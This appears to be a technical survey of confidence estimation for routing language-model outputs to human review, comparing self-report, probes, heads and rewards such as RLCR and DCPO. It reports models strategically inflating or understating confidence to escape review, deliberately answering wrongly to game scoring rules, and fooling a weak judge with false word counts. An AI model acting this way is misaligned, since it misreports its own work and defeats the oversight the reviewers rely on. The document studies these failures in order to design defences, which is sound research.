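# Separating the Confidence Estimator from the Model It Assesses

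## Why a confidence report that triggers review can be distorted

Some of what language models produce is wrong, but checking every output by hand gives up most of the labour the model saves. A common compromise is selective review. Each output gets a confidence score, which is a probability that it is correct, and an expert checks only the outputs that score below a threshold. The confidence estimator is whatever produces this score. It may be the model itself, which writes "80% sure" after its answer. Separating the estimator from the model means taking the score from somewhere else, such as the model's internal states or a second model. The main reason to separate them is that a model trained on reward can sometimes get more reward by stating a confidence that is wrong.

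In *RadAnnotate* (2026), for example, language models label entities in radiology reports, and thresholds on their confidence determine which reports a person must annotate. In its best strict configuration, the system handled 140 of 255 reports without a person. At two minutes a report, that cut human work from 510 minutes to 230. For one label, no threshold reached the target quality, so every report with that label went to a person.

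### The policy, its training and the measures

The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible output. Its network computes these probabilities from intermediate numbers, called activations, that it produces as it processes text. In policy gradient training, the policy samples some outputs and a grader gives each one a task reward. An update to the network then makes each output more likely if its reward was above a baseline, such as the average reward, and less likely if it was below, in proportion to the difference. The update does not distinguish the part of an output that does the task from the part that states a confidence. If outputs ending in "90% sure" get higher rewards than outputs ending in "60% sure", they become more common, whatever the reason for the higher rewards.

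A score is calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that seven in ten of the outputs scored 0.7 are right. AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and poor calibration and poor ranking both raise it.

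A small test in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) puts numbers on these. It covered 100 items, of which a model had got 62 right, and it built a confidence score from seven cheap signals, such as how far four sampled answers agreed. The AUROC was 0.833. The Brier score was 0.147, against 0.236 for stating 0.62 every time. Of the 50 most confident outputs 47 were correct, so a reviewer who took only the other 50 would have met 35 of the 38 errors. (The same 100 labels served to fit and to assess the score, so the figures are illustrative.)

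Stating 0.62 every time would have been perfectly calibrated on those items but useless for deciding what to review. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a stricter standard to analyze approval rules, requiring the report to equal the true probability for each output, not just on average.

### One answer, one threshold

For example, an answer might go to an expert for review only if its reported confidence is below 0.8. A reviewed answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An unreviewed answer always earns 1 in training because nobody checks it. If an answer is right with probability 0.6, an honest report of 0.6 therefore earns 0.6 on average, while a report of 0.8 earns 1.

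Penalizing inaccurate confidence can remove the incentive to exaggerate, but only if the penalty has enough weight. Suppose random audits, which select outputs regardless of their score, reveal enough outcomes to apply a Brier penalty on average. If the true probability is p and the report is r, the expected penalty is (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term is the same for every report, so a false report adds (r − p)² to the expected penalty. Here the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.24 and the exaggerated one 0.28. Exaggerating therefore gains 0.4 in task reward and adds 0.04 to the penalty, so the penalty needs a weight of more than 10 to make the honest report the better choice.

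That figure belongs to this one answer. Closer to the threshold, a smaller lie is enough to skip review, and the cost of the lie shrinks with its square:

| True chance of being right | Reward gained by reporting 0.8 | Extra Brier penalty | Weight above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 100 |
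| 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.0001 | 2,100 |

With a weight of 10, exaggerating confidence is still advantageous for every answer whose chance of being right is between 0.6 and 0.8. A weight of 100 raises the bottom of that range to 0.75 but does not eliminate it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* that for any finite weight on the Brier score, a false report is advantageous in some cases just below a threshold, because crossing it brings a jump in benefit while a small lie incurs almost no penalty. According to an inequality given by Lovén and colleagues, inflating confidence is advantageous whenever the value of approval exceeds the penalty weight times the squared distance to the threshold.

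The designer could also leave the reports inflated and raise the threshold. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that a high enough threshold can sort cases exactly as honest reports would. In the example, with a penalty weight of 10, a threshold of about 0.94 would send to review only the answers with a true chance below 0.8. Every answer between 0.8 and 0.94 would then carry a report of 0.94, which works for routing but misleads anyone who reads the number as a probability. The designer also has to know the size of the reward relative to the penalty. If the weight were below 5, even a threshold of 1 would be too low.

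None of this needs a policy that knows its own chances and decides to lie. Lovén and colleagues are explicit that their model of an informed, calculating agent is a convenience, and that the real claim concerns where the training objective has its peak. They also prove that, for a certain family of policies and under a Brier penalty, honest reporting is not a resting point of policy-gradient training. (A later section takes up the gradients themselves.)

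### Other ways to respond to the incentive

The direction of the distortion depends on what review does for the policy. Suppose the expert corrects mistakes and training credits the policy with the corrected answer, while unreviewed answers earn credit only if they are right. An answer that is right with probability 0.9 then earns 0.9 on average with an honest report, and 1 with a report just under 0.8, which triggers review. Understating confidence gains 0.1 and adds about 0.01 to the penalty, so the penalty again needs a weight of about 10 to keep the report honest, this time against understatement. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) had already treated the general case for human forecasters. Its example is a weather forecaster with a stake in a banquet hall, who gains if the mayor expects rain and moves a ceremony indoors. An expert with such a stake shades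 the forecast towards the decision that benefits her.

The policy can also keep its report accurate but change its work. Lovén and colleagues describe a policy that replaces the best action with a safer, less useful one whose accurately reported confidence meets the threshold. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and Motani, 2026) shows that a badly designed confidence reward can give a policy an incentive to answer wrongly, so that its low stated confidence is calibrated.

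### Evidence from language models

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models respond to such payoffs. Several agents each make a proposal, and a coordinator forwards only those with the highest stated confidence. The researchers froze each proposal and its supporting evidence, then asked the same model to restate its confidence under different announced payoffs, with a neutral repeat as the control. When the payoff rewarded selection, stated confidence rose by 0.218 over the neutral repeat, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff. Adding a Brier score to the payoff reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed, which is consistent with the algebra's prediction of many small exaggerations near a cutoff.

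A reviewer or user who remembers past failures might restrain this. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models that possibility. In each round, a user has a task. She can do it herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or delegate it to an AI agent for a fee that burdens her less than the effort would. The agent knows whether its true chance of success is high or low, and sends a report of "high" or "low". It collects the fee whenever she delegates, even if it then fails. The agent may be honest, or it may be strategic and report whatever brings in the most fees over time. The user doesn't know which kind it is or how able it is. She updates both beliefs over the rounds, but her monitoring is imperfect because she finds out whether the agent would succeed at a task only if she delegates it.

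Arghal and colleagues solve the game for two rounds and prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user took every high report to be honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck, and a false high report would not hurt the agent's reputation. Concern for reputation therefore cannot keep every report honest, but it can limit exaggeration. An agent that cares enough about the second fee may exaggerate on only some of its hard tasks, while one that cares mostly about the present fee exaggerates on all of them. The agent also has a motive to under-report, since it cannot fail and hurt its reputation if the user rejects it. In equilibrium, under-reporting occurs only when the user believes that honest agents are a minority.

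OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b then took the agent's place. The prompt gave it the payoffs, the user's beliefs and its true chance of success, which was either 0.85 or 0.15. Over 4,000 trials, it reported 0.85 on 56% of the tasks where its true chance was 0.15, and on 98% of those where it was 0.85. It exaggerated less often than the theory predicts. In states where the theory predicts that a strategic agent will always exaggerate, the model did so 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate. The 56% rate also depended on the prompt's wording, and was the lowest across five versions, which ranged up to 86%.

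In a second test, the model judged its own chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly, once when asked plainly and once inside the game. Its mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 in the plain version and by 0.192 in the game. Stated confidence rose by only 0.035, so bluffing does not explain most of the increase. The rest came from a 0.061 fall in accuracy, whose cause the experiments did not identify. The clearer result is that stated confidence became a weaker indicator of whether an answer was right. The difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers halved, from 0.285 to 0.139, and among reports of 0.9 or higher the share of correct answers dropped from 87% to 74%.

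Both experiments put the incentive in the prompt, and *The Confidence Game* even told the model that it was strategic and should maximise its payoff. They are good evidence that current models can work out when exaggeration is rewarded and will exaggerate under such instructions. Neither experiment directly tests how far training on reward instils the same habit without any instruction.

### Misreporting and miscalibration

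A model can also be overconfident when nothing is at stake, as gpt-oss-120b was on the plain questions. This is ordinary miscalibration, an error in the estimate. The usual fix is to collect some outcomes, measure how far off the scores are, and rescale them. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using one fitted number and 1,000 spare questions. This kind of rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the outputs, so the AUROC stays the same.

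Strategic misreporting occurs when a model's report departs from its estimate because the report has consequences. Arghal and colleagues isolate it by telling the model its true chances of success, while Zhou and colleagues hold the proposal fixed and change only the payoff. Rescaling corrects much less of this distortion, because once answers with chances of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 are all reported as 0.8, no function of the report can tell them apart. Arghal and colleagues calculate that the model's reporting eliminated 68% of what a trusting user stood to gain from delegation, and that 71% of that loss was information that even a user who knew how the model tends to report could not recover.

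Distortion is harder to identify in a trained policy, because nobody can give the policy a true probability and compare its report. The only remaining check is to compare its reports with outcomes, but outcomes are scarce for outputs that skip review, and inflated confidence makes errors skip review. A bound in Lovén and colleagues' paper implies that about 150 audited outcomes are enough to detect an inflation of 0.2 with error rates of 5%. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the inflation, so detecting an inflation of 0.02 takes about 15,000.

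### Four estimators and what divides their supporters

Self-reported confidence is a probability that the policy includes in its output. A confidence head is a small output layer attached to the policy's network and trained to predict correctness. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers fit to the network's activations without changing the network. An independent verifier is a model with its own weights that evaluates the policy's output.

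Supporters of these options disagree about which is more accurate. Kumaran and colleagues compared two measures of confidence in four language models on factual multiple-choice questions. The confidence the models stated in words separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities they gave to the answer options. Decoding the activations showed that both measures lose some of the information the network encodes, which favours reading confidence from the activations. But stated confidence also helped to predict when a model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the output probabilities, so it contains some information that they lack.

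The other disagreement is about which estimator stays accurate while the policy trains, since the most accurate estimator today may not remain so. Defenders of self-report look to rewards that would favor honest reports. Lovén and colleagues make a formal case for separation, in which the report comes from a critic rewarded only for accuracy. Such a critic has no incentive to inflate its confidence, but the proof assumes that it has all the information the policy has about the policy's chances of success. If the critic's estimates are off by a typical amount σ, the share of outputs that wrongly escape review grows in proportion to σ. An independent verifier may lack some of the policy's information. A head or a probe has access to much more of it, but depends on a network that the task reward is still changing.

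## The case for self-reported confidence with a reward of its own

Every separate estimator has to recover information that the policy's own activations already contain about how likely its answer is to be right. Having the policy report its own confidence avoids that step. It also takes little extra compute, since the policy only has to write a few more words, whereas a second model needs its own training run and another pass over every answer. The policy can also reason about possible mistakes before it gives a number, and training can improve that number just as it improves the answers, provided the reward includes a term for it.

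### What ordinary training does to stated confidence

The usual reward for training a reasoning model is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation, and the model's stated confidence does not affect the reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one paragraph. They deleted some of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model often had to answer on incomplete evidence.

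Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and expected calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. (This measure groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size.) The error fell because accuracy moved closer to a confidence that had been too high all along. At 63% accuracy, a gap of 0.37 means that the model's stated confidence was near 100% on almost every answer, and its AUROC was only 0.50. On six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

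Ordinary training does not always worsen ranking. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that it raised the AUROC of a newer model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.64 to 0.78 on mathematics, though the result varied considerably between runs. Nobody can count on this improvement, because ordinary training does not directly reward it.

### Correctness minus squared error

Damani and colleagues' remedy is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and then states a confidence q. Its reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the squared error of q. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

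p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is the extra Brier penalty for a false report, so an honest report is best and earns p² on average. Since p² grows with p, the policy also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 0.9 chance of being right earns 0.81, and one with a 0.6 chance earns 0.36.

The incentive to improve is uneven, though. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to the expected reward, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. Under a plain correctness reward, both would add 0.1. RLCR never gives a worse answer a higher expected reward, but it rewards progress on hard questions less than a plain correctness reward does.

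Not every honest scoring rule has even this property. Suppose the penalty is logarithmic, so that the policy receives 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. For any given answer, the policy still does best by reporting its true confidence. But an answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported at 0.5, earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, reported at 0, earns 0, so the policy does better here by choosing an answer that is easy to assess over one that might be right.

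| Chance of being right, honestly reported | Correctness minus squared error | Correctness minus twice the squared error | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Damani and colleagues prove the general condition that, at every confidence level, the penalty for a correct answer must not exceed the penalty for a wrong one by more than the reward for correctness. For the squared error, that difference never exceeds 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is just enough. For the logarithm, it grows without limit as confidence approaches 0, so no finite correctness reward is enough unless the designer stops the policy from reporting confidences very close to 0. The third column of the table shows that even the squared error fails once its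 weight exceeds 1.

Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to exploit this loophole in training. In theory, a policy should give up on any question where its chance of being correct is below about 0.648 with the logarithmic reward, or below 0.5 with double-weight squared error. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA with paragraphs missing. Rewarding correctness alone gave 63% accuracy on easy questions and 21% on hard ones. Adding the logarithmic penalty cut these to 20% and 2%, so the relative loss was greatest on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Doubling the squared error gave 53% and 10%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, and some models learned to answer "Unknown" with confidence 0. RLCR's reward gave 63% and 20% on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy on the difficult mathematics by one or two points. On an easier mathematics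 set, however, the logarithmic reward lowered accuracy by only a few points.

### How well it works

On HotpotQA, RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy against 63.0% for ordinary training, but it cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier, as large as the policy, to judge the ordinary model's answers, and RLCR slightly beat it on both calibration error and AUROC. RLCR's advantage was wider on the six unfamiliar datasets, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.58. On mathematics, both had a calibration error of 0.10, but the classifier was better at ranking answers, which determines the ones an expert sees first, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

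Most of the benefit came from the reward and a smaller part from the reasoning. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip its written analysis, calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the ordinarily trained model to write one, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The analysis also more than doubled the length of RLCR's output, from 113 tokens to 249.

Unfamiliar questions remain a weakness. RLCR's calibration error on them was 0.21, much better than 0.46 but still too large for anyone who wants to set a review threshold at 0.8 and treat that as an 80% chance of being correct. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

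Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use the logarithmic score and avoid its loophole in a different way. The model first answers the question. The training procedure then treats that answer as fixed, and the model states a confidence from 0 to 10, which is the only part of the output that earns a reward. The policy can't raise its score by choosing an easier answer to assess, because the answer tokens get no credit. (The researchers cap the confidence just short of 0 and 1, since a failed claim of certainty would otherwise cost an infinite amount.)

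On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, this reduced the calibration error of Llama-3-8B from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A probe trained on the same task was about as well calibrated but ranked answers less well. The improvement partly transferred to kinds of questions the model had not trained on. On medical exam questions, calibration error dropped from 0.45 to 0.11. On commonsense questions, it did not drop, though AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

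### Separate rewards inside one model

*Rewarding Doubt* does not change the model's answers. A designer who wants to improve both answers and confidence could still give each its own reward. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* with a method called DCPO, and they argue that a single combined reward makes the two goals conflict.

Their argument assumes a policy whose average confidence exceeds its accuracy and whose correct outputs tend to be more confident than its incorrect ones. An update towards accuracy makes correct outputs more common, which raises average confidence. An update towards calibration has to lower average confidence, and it does so by making confident outputs rarer, a disproportionate number of which are correct. The inner product of the two gradients equals minus the covariance between correctness and confidence times the slope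 of the calibration loss. Both factors are positive here, so the inner product is negative and the gradients point in partly opposite directions.

The proof's conclusion depends on letting confidence change while holding fixed the accuracy it should match. If correct outputs become more common, accuracy also rises. It rises at least as fast as average confidence, because the stated confidence of right and wrong outputs can differ by at most 1. Under a squared loss, the gap between confidence and accuracy then shrinks or stays the same, and the conflict disappears. RLCR scores each answer against its own outcome, so the proof does not show that RLCR must lose accuracy. There is still a more modest case for separation, because when one reward covers the whole output, a sound derivation followed by a badly chosen confidence score gets less reward than it should, and the update then gives the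 derivation less credit too.

DCPO splits each output at a marker. The tokens before the marker contain the reasoning and the answer, and they receive a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The tokens after it state the confidence, and they receive a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the stated value and a target. The target combines the correctness of this answer with the share of correct answers in a group of eight that the policy samples for the same question. This group average is less noisy than a single 1 or 0. A mask restricts each reward to updating the probabilities of its own tokens.

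Tan and colleagues point out that the absolute difference is not a proper score, so the honest report is not always the best one. Suppose the target gives equal weight to the answer's own correctness and the group's accuracy, and six in ten of the group's answers are right. The target is then 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. A policy that cannot tell whether its answer is right should report 0.6, but its expected loss is 0.24 at 0.6 and only 0.20 at 0.8. DCPO can therefore reward a small exaggeration even when no review is at stake.

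When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO, the model averaged 60.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.128 across five mathematics benchmarks. RLCR averaged 56.5% and 0.139, so DCPO's advantage was almost entirely in accuracy. When they removed only the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error doubled to 0.258. On three programming benchmarks, DCPO matched ordinary training's accuracy of about 51% and reduced calibration error from 0.287 to 0.175.

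Fan and colleagues have since run the same comparison on the same model, as have Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Benchmarks and training settings differ between the rows below, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Mathematics results on Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, DCPO | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, RLCR | Calibration error, DCPO |
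|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 57.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Fan and colleagues | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Wang and colleagues | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

RLCR loses 2.4 points of accuracy in one comparison and about 1 point in another, and gains accuracy in the third. (The loss looks larger against the 60.4% that Ma and colleagues' ordinary model scored when they read its confidence from its output probabilities instead of asking for it.) If the gradients fundamentally conflicted, RLCR should lose accuracy more consistently. On Wang and colleagues' eight general-reasoning benchmarks, RLCR and DCPO both scored 44.0%. DCPO may still be the better method for some tasks, but the results that favor it have not been repeated in every test.

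### Values the model never states

All of these methods write confidence as text, so policy gradient training gets no direct evidence about confidence values that the policy never samples. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from three recent open models and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and that wrong answers also got high values.

They prove that the gradient on any confidence value is proportional to how often the policy already uses it. For example, an answer might have a 0.3 chance of being right, while the policy gives a confidence of 0.9 in 99% of samples and 0.3 in the other 1%. Under a squared-error penalty, the gradient favouring 0.3 is then about 25 times smaller than if the two values were equally common. More than 90% of groups of eight samples would not contain the value 0.3.

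Qwen3-8B trained with RLCR behaved this way. Its calibration error fell during training, but its AUROC did not rise, and it continued to use few distinct confidence values for each question. The model had changed how often it gave each of these values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier mathematics benchmark to a harder one, while mean confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

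Wang and colleagues widen the range before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and give every answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's correctness. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the correct ones. After this preparation, RLCR's calibration error on mathematics fell from 0.14 to 0.09 and its AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. On general reasoning, the error fell from 0.31 to 0.18. Four other methods, including DCPO and *Rewarding Doubt*, also improved, which suggests that a poor starting range had limited all of them.

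CREDO, which Fan and colleagues introduced in September 2026, calculates confidence from token probabilities instead of sampling a number. It reserves two tokens in the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. At a fixed place after the answer and the written analysis, it reads the probabilities the network gives to both tokens and divides the high-confidence probability by their sum. The resulting value is continuous and differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so training can compute exactly how to change the weights to reduce the squared error, without having to sample a better number first. CREDO falls between self-report and a confidence head, since it uses the policy's ordinary output layer but doesn't have the policy state its confidence in words.

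The finer scale helps with selective review because it gives users more thresholds to choose from. On mathematics, Fan and colleagues counted 15 different thresholds a user could set with RLCR, 22 with DCPO and 372 with CREDO. On programming, DCPO gave its highest value to half of all answers, so no threshold could separate them. Among the most confident 80% of mathematics answers, 96.2% were right with CREDO, 94.1% with DCPO and 91.0% with RLCR, though part of that difference reflects CREDO's higher overall accuracy. Sampling also discarded information. Replacing the ordinary model's sampled number with the average of the numbers it might have written raised its AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86 without retraining.

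### Separate tokens, shared weights

Ma and colleagues write that their mask keeps correctness training from affecting confidence, and confidence training from affecting correctness. The mask does prevent a reward for correctness from directly making the token "0.9" more or less likely at the point where the policy states its confidence. But the same weights produce both parts of the output, so an update that changes the reasoning tokens also changes the network that later computes the confidence. The confidence tokens also come after the reasoning and depend on what it contains.

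The experiments confirm that the confidence and answer parts influence each other. When Ma and colleagues trained confidence in one variant of DCPO on outputs that did not come from the current policy, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.3%, which they attribute to interference with reasoning the model had already learned. CREDO divides credit as DCPO does. When Fan and colleagues stopped rewarding its written analysis of confidence, answers became less accurate while calibration hardly changed. CREDO also uses the confidence value to weight each answer in training, with surprising outcomes counting more. Removing this weighting made answers worse in both domains and calibration worse on mathematics. Fan and colleagues conclude that the confidence and answer channels are not independent.

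The mask still has some value. Self-report is attractive partly because the shared weights let the model draw on its reasoning when it estimates its confidence. But they also mean the mask cannot guarantee that rewarding the task will leave the estimator unchanged.

### Confessions

OpenAI has tried a form of self-report that is broader than a probability. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which the model completes its task and then writes a confession, which lists the objectives the answer should have met, whether it met them, and any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the confession for honesty alone. The model keeps the reward for its answer even if the confession reveals that it cheated to get it.

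The judge can make mistakes, so a policy might learn to fool it. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be easier. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick gets more reward on average. A false confession may also fool the judge half the time, but a true one only has to point to the trick, which the judge can easily check. As long as the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time, an honest confession gets more reward than a false one.

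They tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The task was to write sentences with prescribed word counts, and the judge was bad at counting. The policy learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that did not have twelve words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers. The same model also judged the confessions, yet their accuracy kept rising, to nearly 100%.

The result supports self-report where the policy can identify what it did. It applies less well to confidence in an answer, because Barak and colleagues also found that models were more likely to fail to confess when the failure came from genuine confusion. A policy can't confess an error it hasn't detected, but an expert reviewer needs a warning about those errors as much as any others.

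### When avoiding review pays

None of these rewards includes the gain that caused the problem in the opening example, where an answer that skipped review earned full marks. RLCR, *Rewarding Doubt*, DCPO and CREDO check every training answer against a known solution, whatever the stated confidence. Confessions come with a promise that confessing won't reduce the answer's reward. The experiments show that models can learn to report their confidence much more accurately when nothing else depends on the report. They don't test what happens when low reported confidence triggers a review that may take away the answer's reward.

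A penalty large enough to stop the policy from exaggerating its confidence would also teach it to give deliberately wrong answers. In the opening example, where an answer had a 0.6 chance of being right, honest reporting got the higher reward only when the penalty weight was above 10. But with a correctness reward of 1, any weight above 1 makes a deliberate error score higher than an honest attempt in some cases. At a weight of 10, the honest 0.6 answer scores 0.6 − 2.4, or −1.8, while a deliberately wrong answer reported at 0 scores 0.

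The better reply is to keep review out of the reward by training only on tasks with known solutions. This works for mathematics and for code with good tests. It is hardest in the fields that most need selective review, because the expert's verdict is often the only label available there.

Where review has to affect the task reward, DCPO's division of credit at least keeps that reward away from the confidence tokens. These would be rewarded only for accuracy, using outcomes from random audits, so the weight of the penalty would no longer matter. The reasoning tokens would still receive more reward whenever an answer skipped review. Suppose half the answers have a 0.7 chance of being right and half have 0.95. With honest reports, the first half would fall below the 0.8 threshold and go to an expert. If the reasoning drifted towards a style that made the two kinds indistinguishable, the best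 available report for both would be their average, 0.825. Every report would then be perfectly calibrated and above the threshold, so no answer would go to review.

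## The case for reading confidence from the model's activations

A confidence head or probe computes its score from the policy's activations, so the policy never outputs the score and policy gradient training has no confidence token to act on. This removes the most direct way for training to produce a false report. Supporters also claim that activations contain information about whether an answer is right that stated confidence leaves out. The 2026 evidence is mixed, partly because studies trained their probes to predict different things.

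### How to build a head or a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer gives every token a list of numbers, its activation vector. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each. A linear probe takes one such vector h, multiplies each number by a fitted weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

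z = w · h + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. This is logistic regression. A confidence head can use the same formula, but it is part of the policy's network, and training it may change the rest of that network.

To get labelled examples for fitting the weights, researchers have the policy answer many questions, save its activations, and mark each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A program can mark answers in mathematics. For forecasts written in free text, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, used another language model to judge whether each forecast matched what happened. Researchers then fit the weights by minimizing the average of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], where y is the label. This is the logarithmic penalty again, so it favours calibrated scores. Some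 policies learned to answer "Unknown" when this penalty was part of their reward, but it can't have that effect here if it is never used to train the policy.

A token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it, so the choice of token determines what information a probe can use. A probe applied to the last token of the question can estimate how often the policy gets such questions right, but it can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one to the same question. A probe applied to a token after the answer can assess the answer itself.

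A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. In Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting model, which has 36 layers, probes ranked answers best when they read layers 19 to 24. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) trained probes to detect arithmetic errors that appeared earlier in the text. Their probes performed exactly at chance when they read the last token before the first layer had processed it.

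A probe can also combine many tokens. Mean pooling averages their vectors, and attention pooling takes an average whose weights depend on the tokens. Covariance pooling projects each vector onto two fitted sets of directions, multiplies every value from one set by every value from the other, and averages the products over the tokens. This lets the probe use features that matter only in combination, but makes it nonlinear. Sarfati and colleagues found that the choice of pooling affected calibration more than ranking. They used covariance pooling because their attention probes ranked forecasts well but were persistently overconfident.

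A probe needs to be tested on questions that were not used to fit it, not just on new answers to the same questions. If a policy answers each question ten times and the answers are split at random between fitting and testing, a probe can do well just by recognizing the questions. Goel and colleagues checked for this by holding out whole problems along with all their variants, and their results changed by at most 0.003. Choosing a layer also requires separate data. Sarfati and colleagues tried 756 combinations of 36 layers, three kinds of pooling and seven positions in the text. For their main forecasting model, they appear to have picked the best combination using scores on the test questions, which would slightly inflate its score. For two other models, they used separate validation questions to choose.

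### Where the estimator's own loss goes

Training a head requires deciding whether its loss should change the network underneath it, a choice that does not come up with self-report. The derivative of the loss above with respect to the activation vector is (p − y)w. For a right answer that the head scores at 0.6, this is −0.4w, so moving the activations along w reduces the loss. If nothing blocks the derivative, it continues back through the layers and changes the weights that produce both the activations and the policy's answers.

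| Arrangement | What the estimator's loss changes | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | The estimator and the policy's network | The network can develop new features that predict errors | The policy's answers may change as well |
| Estimator's loss blocked | The estimator only | The policy stays as it was, and fitting is cheap | The estimator can use only features that already exist |
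| Copied network | The estimator and the copy | Features can adapt without affecting the policy | There is a second network to store and run |

A stop-gradient between the head and the network produces the second arrangement. So does fitting a probe to saved activations, because the loss then has no network to update. Either way, the estimator's loss can't change the policy, but training on the task reward still changes the network that the estimator reads.

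All three arrangements are older than today's language models. Terrance DeVries and Graham Taylor used joint training for image classifiers in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018). They had no labels for confidence, so they trained the confidence estimate through the classification loss. A second output of the network gave a confidence c, and during training they replaced the classifier's prediction with c times the prediction plus 1 − c times the correct answer. Lower confidence therefore revealed more of the correct answer, but it also increased a penalty of −λ ln c in the loss.

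Suppose the network gives the right class a probability of 0.2. A confidence c of 0.5 gives it a hint that raises this to 0.6, which reduces the classification loss by 1.10 but adds a penalty of 0.69λ. If the network already gives the right class 0.9, the same hint reduces the classification loss by only 0.05. For any λ between about 0.08 and 1.6, this hint lowers the total loss on the hard image but not on the easy one, so c becomes a measure of difficulty.

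This resembles the earlier case in which an expert's corrections counted in the policy's favour, so the policy scored better by understating its confidence. To guard against the same problem, DeVries and Taylor adjusted λ during training to keep the total penalty for hints near a target. They also offered hints on only half of each batch, because a network that can get the answers to hard cases from hints is less likely to learn them.

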